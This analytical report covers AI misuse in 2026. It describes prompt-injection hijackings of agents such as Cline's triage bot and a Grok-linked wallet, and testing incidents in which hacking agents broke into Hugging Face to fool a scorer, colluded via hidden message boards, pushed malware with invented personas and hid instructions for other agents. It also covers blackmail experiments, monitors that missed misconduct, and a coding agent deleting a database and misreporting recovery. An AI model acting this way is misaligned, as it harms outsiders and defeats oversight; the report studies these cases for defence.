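The LiteLLM compromise in March had victims. LiteLLM is a program that lets a company's software use models from several providers, so it often has access to the keys for all of them. TeamPCP, the criminal group that later spread the DUSTMAKER malware, claimed to have compromised LiteLLM and several other projects on GitHub, including a security scanner called Trivy.

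The group planted a program that stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens from the systems where companies build their software. The group then made money from the stolen credentials by working with ransomware and extortion gangs. Mandiant responded to many cases linked to the wider campaign, but Google Threat Intelligence Group did not publish a total for the losses.

The supply-chain attack on LiteLLM succeeded, but TeamPCP's own program did the stealing and didn't need anyone's agent to take part. It would therefore count as an attack on AI systems, but it should not be counted as an agent hijacking.

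In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded from such cases that the most capable models "remain highly resilient to direct compromise", but that the connectors, libraries and skill files around them were easier targets. The group had not seen attackers make a breakthrough in bypassing the models' core security.

Google's judgement is consistent with contests in which every model failed, because it concerns what attackers had been seen doing rather than what they could do with enough effort. Criminals already know how to corrupt a software library, and the corrupted code reaches everyone who installs it, whichever model they use, whereas an injection may work on one model and fail on the next. Google makes a frontier model, so it has some interest in this conclusion, although the LiteLLM case supports it.

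### Hijackings with victims

The best-documented hijacking of 2026 began with the title of a bug report for Cline, a popular coding agent. Cline's developers used a second agent, built on Claude, to sort problems reported on GitHub. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an attacker reportedly hijacked that sorting agent through prompt injection. The attacker then tampered with stored files in Cline's automated build system to obtain the credentials for publishing new versions.

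On 17 February 2026, the attacker used one of those credentials to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed OpenClaw on users' computers without their consent. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. Fewer than 4,000 people may have been affected, since automated systems also download packages and some people download them twice.

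The investigation *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concluded that the attacker had found a security researcher's test attack and used it before the researcher announced it. The attacker therefore had to do very little work to turn the demonstration into a crime.

Cline described the OpenClaw software as non-malicious and found no evidence that the attacker had exposed users' data. The attack succeeded without a measured loss, but the attacker could have used the same access to deliver a program that steals passwords. In the Nx attack of August 2025, malware used developers' own AI assistants against them and collected victims' secrets.

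The clearest financial loss involved Grok, xAI's chatbot. A service called Bankr had automatically created a cryptocurrency wallet for Grok's account on X, and anyone who could influence that account's posts could also influence the wallet. In May 2026, an attacker sent a message in Morse code that led Grok and Bankr's own agent to transfer 3 billion tokens. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

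The attacker had first given the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer tools, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Bankr said that about 80% of the money later came back and that the rest was in dispute, which leaves a loss of about $30,000 if the tokens were worth $150,000. Even the full $150,000 is less than 1% of what the fake finance chief reportedly cost one company in 2024.

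### Is hijacking routine yet?

The table shows the strongest level of evidence for each case, including two from earlier in this report.

| Case | Level of evidence | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | Demonstration | None reported |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Demonstration | None reported |
| Fake Sentry errors | Demonstration on real targets | None reported |
| Instructions on public web pages | Attempt | No confirmed victims in the scans |
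| Criminals' injection tools | Offered for sale, use unconfirmed | No victims named |
| Malicious OpenClaw skills | Attempt | Number of victims unknown |
| LiteLLM | Successful attack, but not a hijacking | Stolen keys, total loss unknown |
| Nx packages | Successful attack | Stolen secrets |
| AI vendor's testing environment | Successful attack | Stolen keys for several AI providers |
| Cline | Successful attack | About 4,000 unwanted downloads |
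| Grok's wallet | Measured loss | At least $150,000, mostly returned |

Some writers have claimed more than this evidence shows. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, cited the Google and Forcepoint reports as showing that attackers were now executing injections against AI systems in everyday use. Google had found instructions on web pages but had not seen an agent carry them out. Gibney, writing for Forcepoint in August 2026, called injection a "field-deployed threat" in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, but the new evidence there was a laboratory test on one email summariser with no safeguards.

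The evidence from ordinary websites fits the view that hijacking is mostly experimental much better than the view that it is routine. Instructions aimed at agents are rare, few are meant to obtain anything valuable, and the models tested usually ignored them. Only site owners' attempts to keep AI companies' crawlers away could fairly be called routine.

In software development, by contrast, attackers have moved past experimenting, though a handful of known campaigns in about a year is too few to call hijacking routine. The Nx, Cline and AI vendor attacks all reached developers' tools, as does DUSTMAKER. Coding agents can run commands, often work near valuable credentials, and must read packages and bug reports from strangers. One successful attack can reach thousands of people, so the number of incidents understates how many people hijacking could affect.

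The confirmed victims' losses came from attacks that used a bug report, a post on X, software packages and a testing system, and none came from an agent visiting an ordinary website. Web scans are therefore a poor way to estimate how many hijackings succeed, and a fall in malicious web pages would not be very reassuring.

The known cases also came to light in ways that most thefts would not. The unauthorised version of Cline was on a public download site, the Nx thieves posted stolen data on public pages, and cryptocurrency transfers usually leave a public record. But the owner of a hijacked email assistant may never find out. Hijacked inboxes could be much more common than reported, and nobody has published a count that would show whether they are.

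## Agents that cause harm nobody asked for

The most serious known cases of model-initiated harm came from tests of hacking ability in 2026. Testers asked agents to break into practice targets, but some of the agents attacked real people and organisations instead, without any outsider directing them.

### What counts, and whether it is misuse

Suppose Rosa, the bakery owner, asks her assistant to arrange a flour delivery for Friday. If a network fault sends the order twice, that is an ordinary malfunction, because the model did not choose to order twice. If Rosa types 500 sacks when she means five and the assistant orders 500, it has followed a bad instruction. If hidden text in a supplier's email makes the assistant pick that supplier, someone has hijacked it. But if Friday is fully booked and the assistant cancels another bakery's delivery to free a slot, the harm is model-initiated, because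 Rosa asked only for flour and the assistant chose a harmful way to get it.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genies in stories who grant a wish in a way the wisher would never have agreed to. The name suits the 2026 cases because the agents were mostly still trying to do what they were told.

Misuse normally implies a person who uses something wrongly, and the 2024 study's definition excluded harm initiated by a model. It is therefore clearer to describe any shift towards self-directed agents as a change in AI harm rather than, strictly speaking, in misuse. Misuse can also mean careless use, as when someone misuses a ladder, but that broader meaning would put a careless tester in the same category as a fraudster.

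### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

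ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw, so they looked for ways to fool it. They hoped private data on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. On 11 July they gained control of one of the company's servers, and by early the next morning they had reached private database records and code. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on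 13 July.

Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. Another 30 or so mainly wanted solutions or other agents' work. An AI made these classifications, and the investigators did not check them in detail. OpenAI was not using a scorer that read the agents' records. The agents could have got full marks with the flags they already had, so they did not need the break-in even to cheat.

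The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part. One agent refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a compromised system. No agent alerted a person, and the investigators found at most six that considered doing so.

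The 700 attackers were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched. Most of the others probably never found the message board, so this is less reassuring than if they had decided against joining.

Some agents joined because another agent assigned them a job. This closely resembles indirect prompt injection, but it was not hijacking in the sense used here, because no person was behind the messages and nobody wanted the harm.

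About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters for dangerous hacking requests switched off. Wijk and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, because there was far too much for three people to read. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. The number of messages and the path of the attack are therefore more certain than why the agents acted as they did.

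### Thousands of edits to a German wiki

OpenAI's agents also overwhelmed a much smaller site, a German wiki. Townsend (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, reports that they made 15,000–18,000 edits over three months, or about 165 to 200 a day, and fought the moderator's attempts to remove their posts. A moderator who spent half a minute on each edit would need at least 125 hours to review them all.

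The agents took over a website, not somebody else's agent, so despite the headline this was not hijacking as defined here. It is also hard to count, because an incident database would probably record it as one incident, the same as a single deleted file, even though the moderator had to deal with thousands of unwanted actions.

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents had been trying to find a flag in a simulated company network. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to find out the most the models could do.

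The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, and the institute counted 19 such actions. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, and the tenth was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 44 runs, with five other models, produced no such action. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the same test but gives the figure for Claude Mythos 5 alone, nine runs out of 43.

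Nine in 43 is 21%, but this is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way because the runs affected one another. One agent left account details and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agent as telling the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real-world harm, but it said that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped them.

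The agent also hid instructions where other developers' coding assistants might read them, so harm started by a model can include attempts to hijack other agents. The owners of those assistants would have needed the same defences as against a human hijacker.

A mistake in the prompt had led agents in some runs to believe that no permitted solution existed. That probably encouraged them to look elsewhere, but it cannot fully explain their behavior, because some agents did the same when they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave people on the internet alone, because the institute had not thought this necessary for models with safety training.

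### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the attack with a simulated internet to find out whether the model had simply made a mistake (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They inserted up to 16 statements into the agent's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

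As the researchers added more of these statements, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 replays. An explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than information about who would get hurt.

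When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. The most common was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, as many real programmers' projects do. It also argued that the exercise had to have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad reason, all of which favoured carrying on, and they call this "motivated reasoning".

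The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, running each one several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in the runs where it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
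| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither zero proves that a model is safe. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so it might go further if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 gave a better reason, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, which may be why they behaved well.

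UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra, OpenAI's newer model, attacked more often than its predecessors. This result is hard to interpret too, because Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

### Anthropic's reply and its own incidents

Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct in the British test "a severe form of dishonesty". By then the company had found four similar incidents in its own testing, some of which caused harm.

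All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. In one exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

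Anthropic at first described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. In September, after studying the models' reasoning and rerunning parts of the incidents, Anthropic withdrew that account. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing. The correction makes Anthropic look worse, which is a reason to take it seriously.

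### Are the scenarios contrived?

Before 2026, the best-known evidence of model-initiated harm came from experiments that researchers designed to provoke it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the agent learns that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

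One objection is that the researchers strongly steered the agent towards blackmail. They put the threat and the secret close together in a short set of emails and left the agent few other ways to protect itself. A model trained on a lot of fiction might recognise the plot and continue it. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios were artificial and said it had not seen this behaviour in real use.

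After the 2026 incidents, it is no longer plausible that models do serious unrequested harm only when an experimenter has set up the opportunity, so part of this objection fails. OpenAI and the British testers were trying to measure hacking skill, not to provoke misconduct, and the agents found real victims on their own.

But the conditions were still unusual. The testers had told the agents to hack something, and many of the tasks were impossible. The agents also broke rules to finish their tasks rather than to save themselves, so the incidents provide little support for the fear that an AI office assistant will blackmail its boss. Separately, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage AI safety research, although it could not rule out that the models had recognised the test.

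*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the three investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The attack does seem to have been a major warning shot, but the worry that it might be the last was too pessimistic, since the wiki edits and Anthropic's fourth incident came to light within weeks.

Experiments and real incidents are also hard to compare because models act differently depending on whether they judge a situation to be real. In the 2025 experiments, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in about 7% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. In the 2026 cases, agents seem to have justified attacks on the grounds that the targets were simulated. An artificial test can therefore understate or overstate the harm a model would do in real use, since the model may behave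 better than usual if it suspects its conduct is being tested and worse if it decides its victims are imaginary.

### Why the agents did it

Weak containment explains how the agents reached real victims. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. It does not explain why some agents attacked strangers once they could. The British agents all had internet access, and in 112 of the 122 runs they took no action against anyone outside the test.

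In some cases, the agent may have failed to see that its target was real. One of Anthropic's research models decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet and stopped when it realised its mistake, though stopping may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns. Such a mistake does not explain the Hugging Face attack, in which agents wrote that the company was off limits, or the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it was allowed to attack it. Mythos 5 is harder to classify, because it kept saying that its targets were simulated, but evidence to the contrary barely changed what it did. In Anthropic's reruns, it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

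The pursuit of a score or a finished task explains more of the behaviour. The Hugging Face attackers organised themselves to fool a scorer, and Mythos 5's bad reasons all allowed it to keep going. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may favour models that believe whatever helps them complete a task. They present this as a hypothesis because they could not see how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single cause. The records did contain biased reasoning, but it did not become more common during training, which is some evidence against the hypothesis.

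An agent can pursue a high score and still refuse to hurt anyone for it, so these attacks also required some disregard for harm. Across the models in the British replays, only 11% to 57% of attacks included any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. But the disregard was only partial, as Opus 4.7 attacked much less often in reruns with clues that it lacked permission, and an agent in the Hugging Face attack stopped another from sending a deceptive email. Most likely, the agents gave far too little weight to other people's interests while pursuing their tasks, and poorly contained tests made it possible for them to harm real people.

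Isolating tests better would prevent most incidents of this kind, but it would not help with agents in ordinary use, because customers want their agents to have internet access.

### Cases among ordinary customers

Nobody has reported a customer's agent doing anything on the scale of the Hugging Face attack without being asked to. UK AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic thinks such activity is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as bad as its four. But those transcripts came mainly from its own testing and training, so they are weak evidence about customers' agents.

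The known customer cases are smaller. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an app. Lemkin said he had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The agent also wrongly told him he could not recover the data. The case of the Australian whose assistant removed a stranger from a fitness class is closer to the 2026 incidents, because the assistant hurt an outsider to finish its task.

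These cases show a milder form of the same fault, in which an agent does something its user had forbidden or would have forbidden, but they do not show sustained deception of strangers. The difference in severity is probably partly real, since commercial models come with safeguards that the testers had turned off. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked its three main incidents, and that the filter in its coding agent's "auto mode" would have blocked two of them. However, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation.

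That false belief can also arise in real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that 0.76% of traffic from the company's internal use of its models showed signs that the model thought it was in a simulation. Most of those cases were presumably harmless. But an agent handling thousands of jobs a day could make this mistake often, and some of those jobs will involve other people's money or files.

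Cases among customers are also less likely to be discovered. After an incident, a developer can search its test records for similar ones, but the person who lost a place in the fitness class may have blamed the gym. The lack of known severe cases among customers is some evidence that they are rare, but minor ones could be common without anyone knowing.

### Who is responsible

When a criminal's agent exceeds its orders, the criminal is an obvious person to blame, but in the 2026 incidents nobody had set out to hurt anyone. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). That argument does not depend on anyone at OpenAI having wanted the break-in.

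Some of the timeline supports California. Wijk and colleagues report that by 26 June agents had gained administrator access to OpenAI's software store and were leaving messages for one another there. On 4 July, their heavy use of the store caused an outage. OpenAI paused some of its tests, worked on the security flaw and moved to a fresh copy of the store, then approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages again. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. How damaging this is to OpenAI depends on how much the company had noticed by 7 July.

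OpenAI can reply that it responded to the problem it had found, and that other testers were taking similar risks. UK AISI says that switching off filters and allowing internet access had been common practice in tests of leading models. No one has reported an earlier attack in which hundreds of agents cooperated. These points help explain why the scale of the attack was harder to foresee, but they are a much weaker excuse for running tens of thousands of hacking agents, many with impossible tasks, through a shared system that other agents had just broken into.

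If the argument succeeds, it could apply to more than AI companies. A government institute ran the British test and accepted that its own design choices had partly enabled what happened. In Anthropic's incidents, an outside partner had built the exercises. In each case, the organisation running the test could have limited the damage fairly easily by controlling what the agents could access. A customer like Lemkin has less control. He can keep an agent away from his live database, but he cannot inspect its training, so more of the responsibility for how it behaves should fall on the developer.

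Outsiders still have little evidence to judge any of this by. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that independent researchers trace such behaviour to specific training runs. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. OpenAI's agreement with the three investigators excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the origin of the behaviour in training. California's allegation is about those safeguards, so the best public account of the attack does not answer the lawsuit's central question.

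## Arguments that the mix will shift, premise by premise

The argument that hijacking will make up a growing share of AI misuse has four premises:

1. More agents have access to valuable things, such as money, files and passwords.
2. A useful share of attempts to hijack them will keep succeeding.
3. Automation makes each attempt cheap.
4. Attackers go where the returns are highest.

All four premises are at least partly true. But they support a prediction of more hijackings much better than a prediction that hijacking will make up a larger share of AI misuse, because cheap automation also helps criminals who don't hijack agents.

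### More agents with valuable access

Use of agents is growing very fast from a small base. In July 2026, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ChatGPT Work, its newer agent for other multi-step tasks, together passed 10 million weekly users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), put the figure at more than 35 million by the end of September. ChatGPT Work was less than two weeks old at the July count, so growth this fast probably won't last. The September figure is still only about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

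Agents are more common at work. Using OpenAI's data, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that, as of June, fewer than 1% of active users with individual accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with 17.3% of those with accounts through an organisation. Workplace agents probably interest attackers more, because they are more likely to have access to customer records or cloud credentials than an agent that plans holidays.

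The consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey also shows large companies ahead in adopting agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Such figures depend heavily on who answers and what counts as adoption. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that 36% of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, so the survey's overall averages are a poor guide to ordinary firms.

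Agents are also getting more access. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) dates the change to early 2026, when ordinary users began letting agents work on their desktops and manage their calendars. In December, OpenAI made its personal assistants, called dots, available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices that a TV the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and requests a refund once the user approves.

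That approval step is the best reason to doubt the premise, because an agent that needs approval to act is less useful to a hijacker. The marketing news site PPC Land describes a survey in which only 4% of teams let agents act without any human approval, while 38.1% required approval for every action. But another 52.6% let agents take some actions automatically, and a hijacker may need only a routine-looking action, such as opening a file or sending a message. The premise is still mostly right, because approval makes agents' access less valuable but not worthless.

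### Whether attacks will keep working

Developers might make agents so hard to fool that their extra access stops mattering. Many published attacks already fail almost every time against the newest models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested whether these failures meant developers had nearly solved the problem.

The Google DeepMind researchers built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses tools for an ordinary task, such as booking a tutoring session. A swarm of 16 attacking AI agents in eight teams tried to make it do something unrelated, such as recording someone's blood pressure. The attacking agents shared notes, saw one another's best attempts and together had up to 320 tries at each scenario. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one try worked. The last three targets are open-weight models.

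| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

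The weaker attacker never succeeded against Argon, but a swarm running on Argon itself succeeded in about a third of the scenarios.

These figures overstate the danger to Google's customers, because the researchers had switched off the defences outside the model and gave the attackers a score after every try. The harmless goals probably made the attacks easier too, since nothing in the requests looked dangerous. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to separate a model's ability to ignore planted instructions from its knowledge of security. They also point out that an attacker could chain harmless steps. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are routine tasks that together amount to a ransomware attack.

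The same table contains some evidence against the premise. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 27% of scenarios within 150 tries when it attacked itself, while Argon succeeded against itself in 13%. The success rate halved even though the attacker had improved along with the target. But one step between models is weak evidence of a trend, and the rate had earlier risen from 18% with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Teaching models to ignore planted instructions also doesn't stop them from acting on false information. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested a simulated share-trading agent that reads market news. Attempts to give the agent orders changed its decision in 14% of runs, while false or misleading information changed it in 62%. A short report that a company's chief executive had been arrested overnight changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. An outsider who planted such a story to profit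 from the agent's trades would be hijacking the agent, even though the text contains no instructions for a filter to detect.

The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old, cheap model, and a better model might be less easily fooled by the story. The paper argues that real trading agents also need cheap, fast models, because the chance to profit from news can disappear in seconds. That seems right for trading, but an agent that pays invoices has time to check them.

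Success rates can fall without undermining the premise, as long as they stay high enough for attacks to be worthwhile. That threshold depends on how much an attack costs.

### Cheap attempts and costly failures

An automated injection attempt already costs very little in computing. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes an automated attacker that works through 132 known ways of writing an injection and revises the ones that fail. Each attempt takes 0.6 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for three other tools once their training is included. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, a thousand attempts cost about 50 cents. An attacker would also have to pay for access to a commercial model.

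In the test, however, the automated attacker knew what the user had asked for and learned after each attempt whether it had worked. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that real attackers rarely know this much and risk being caught each time they fail. Computing may therefore be the smallest part of what a theft requires. A thief also has to place the text where agents will read it, avoid being blocked after the first few failures, and turn whatever the agent hands over into money, and automation helps much less with these tasks.

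Criminals may not have access to the best attacking models either. When Kurakin and colleagues ran their swarm on the three open-weight models, it succeeded against Argon in 0% to about 3% of scenarios within 150 tries, compared with 13% when the swarm itself ran on Argon. A criminal who wanted to use Argon would have to get past the safety filters that the researchers had switched off. But the open-weight swarms succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in at least 85% of scenarios, so freely available models are good enough to attack anyone whose agent is a few versions behind.

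### What a hijacking pays

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of why criminals choose one attack over another. The value of an attack is the profit from each victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. For hijacking, it helps to split the number of victims into the agents an attacker reaches and the share that obey:

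return = agents reached × success rate × value per success − cost

Suppose a thief emails hidden instructions to people whose assistants read their mail. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Agents reached | Success rate | Value per success | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10,000 | 0.5% | $40 | $1,500 | $500 |
| Three times as many agents | 30,000 | 0.5% | $40 | $1,500 | $4,500 |
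| The same, with defences ten times better | 30,000 | 0.05% | $40 | $1,500 | −$900 |
| The same, with cheaper attacks | 30,000 | 0.05% | $40 | $300 | $300 |

When the number of agents triples, the thief's profit rises ninefold, because the cost stays the same. Better defences then turn the profit into a loss. A thief who expects a loss will not send the emails, so the defences also prevent the few hijackings that would still have worked. If attacks get cheaper, sending the emails becomes profitable again, even though only 15 agents obey, compared with 50 at the start.

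More generally, suppose the number of agents reached grows by a factor of *a*, the value of each success grows by a factor of *v*, and the success rate falls by a factor of *d*. The thief's takings before costs change by a factor of *a* × *v* ÷ *d*. Better defence outweighs wider adoption when *d* is greater than *a* × *v*. If three times as many people use agents and each agent can reach twice as much money, the thief takes less only if the success rate falls more than sixfold.

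Google's recent progress would not be enough in that case. Between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Argon, the strongest attacker's success rate within 150 tries fell about fivefold, from 66% to 13%. If attackers had improved at the same time, the fall would be only about twofold, from 27% to 13%. The comparison is rough because these figures are shares of test scenarios, not the chance that a single email works. It still suggests defences have to improve very quickly to keep up with adoption like the past year's.

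The success rate in the formula is also an average over all agents in use. If nine in ten agents never obey a hijacker's instructions and the tenth obeys half the time, the average is 5%, however good the best models are. The future of hijacking may therefore depend more on how many companies run cheap or outdated agents than on the next frontier model.

The fourth premise, that attackers follow the returns, is reasonable for criminals who want money. Carlini and colleagues limit their model to these criminals and note that other attackers act out of curiosity, ideology or the interests of a state. A spy, for example, might hijack one official's assistant even at a financial loss. Criminals also don't know the returns from an attack until somebody has tried it, which may help explain why Google's web scan found mostly harmless instructions and pranks.

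Some attacks on agents may become profitable suddenly, once enough agents are in use. A fake 30-word news post that makes one trading agent sell a few shares will hardly move the price, so whoever planted it gains almost nothing. If thousands of agents read the same feed and sell together, the same post could be very profitable. A lack of attacks while agents are rare is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when they are common.

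### More hijackings, a similar share

Suppose there is one hijacking and 99 cases of capability exploitation this year, and 10 hijackings and 297 cases of exploitation a few years later. Hijacking has grown tenfold and exploitation threefold, but hijacking is still only about 3% of the total. With 297 cases of exploitation, there would have to be 99 hijackings for hijacking to make up a quarter of the total.

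Hijacking's share can rise only if hijacking grows faster than exploitation, and none of the four premises establishes that it will. The argument needs a further premise about exploitation, for example that defenders are closing off the old methods or that agents have little left to add to them. The evidence from 2026 suggests the opposite, since agents have made old-fashioned hacking faster and cheaper.

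Fast growth is easier from a tiny base, and in this example hijacking's share has more than tripled. That share could grow while exploitation still dominates, so people who predict growth in hijacking and people who predict that exploitation will dominate disagree only if one side expects hijacking to become a large part of the mix.

### Why exploitation may keep its lead

The rival argument's first premise is that more people can be attacked directly than through an agent. A hijacker needs the victim to have an agent with useful access, whereas a fraudster with a cloned voice needs only a phone number. If the two kinds of attack succeed equally often and pay equally well, the one with more targets earns more. This advantage will shrink as agents spread, but it is still large, since only about 3% of ChatGPT's users use agents.

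Open-weight models strengthen the argument. Anyone can download one and run it on their own or rented hardware, so a criminal doesn't have to steal an account or hijack an agent to get an AI that will help. The model's developer cannot see the requests, ban the user or withdraw the model. Users can also retrain it to stop refusing. Safeguards on the best commercial models may therefore push criminals towards open-weight ones without reducing exploitation by much.

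How much this matters depends on what the open models can do. Kurakin and colleagues cite scores on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Gemini 4 Argon reached 87.4% of the capabilities the test measures. Among the open models, GLM-5.3 reached 54.4%, Kimi K3 32.2% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 24.7%. A criminal who needs the best hacking model therefore still has a reason to target commercial accounts, but the open models are probably good enough for phishing emails or routine break-ins.

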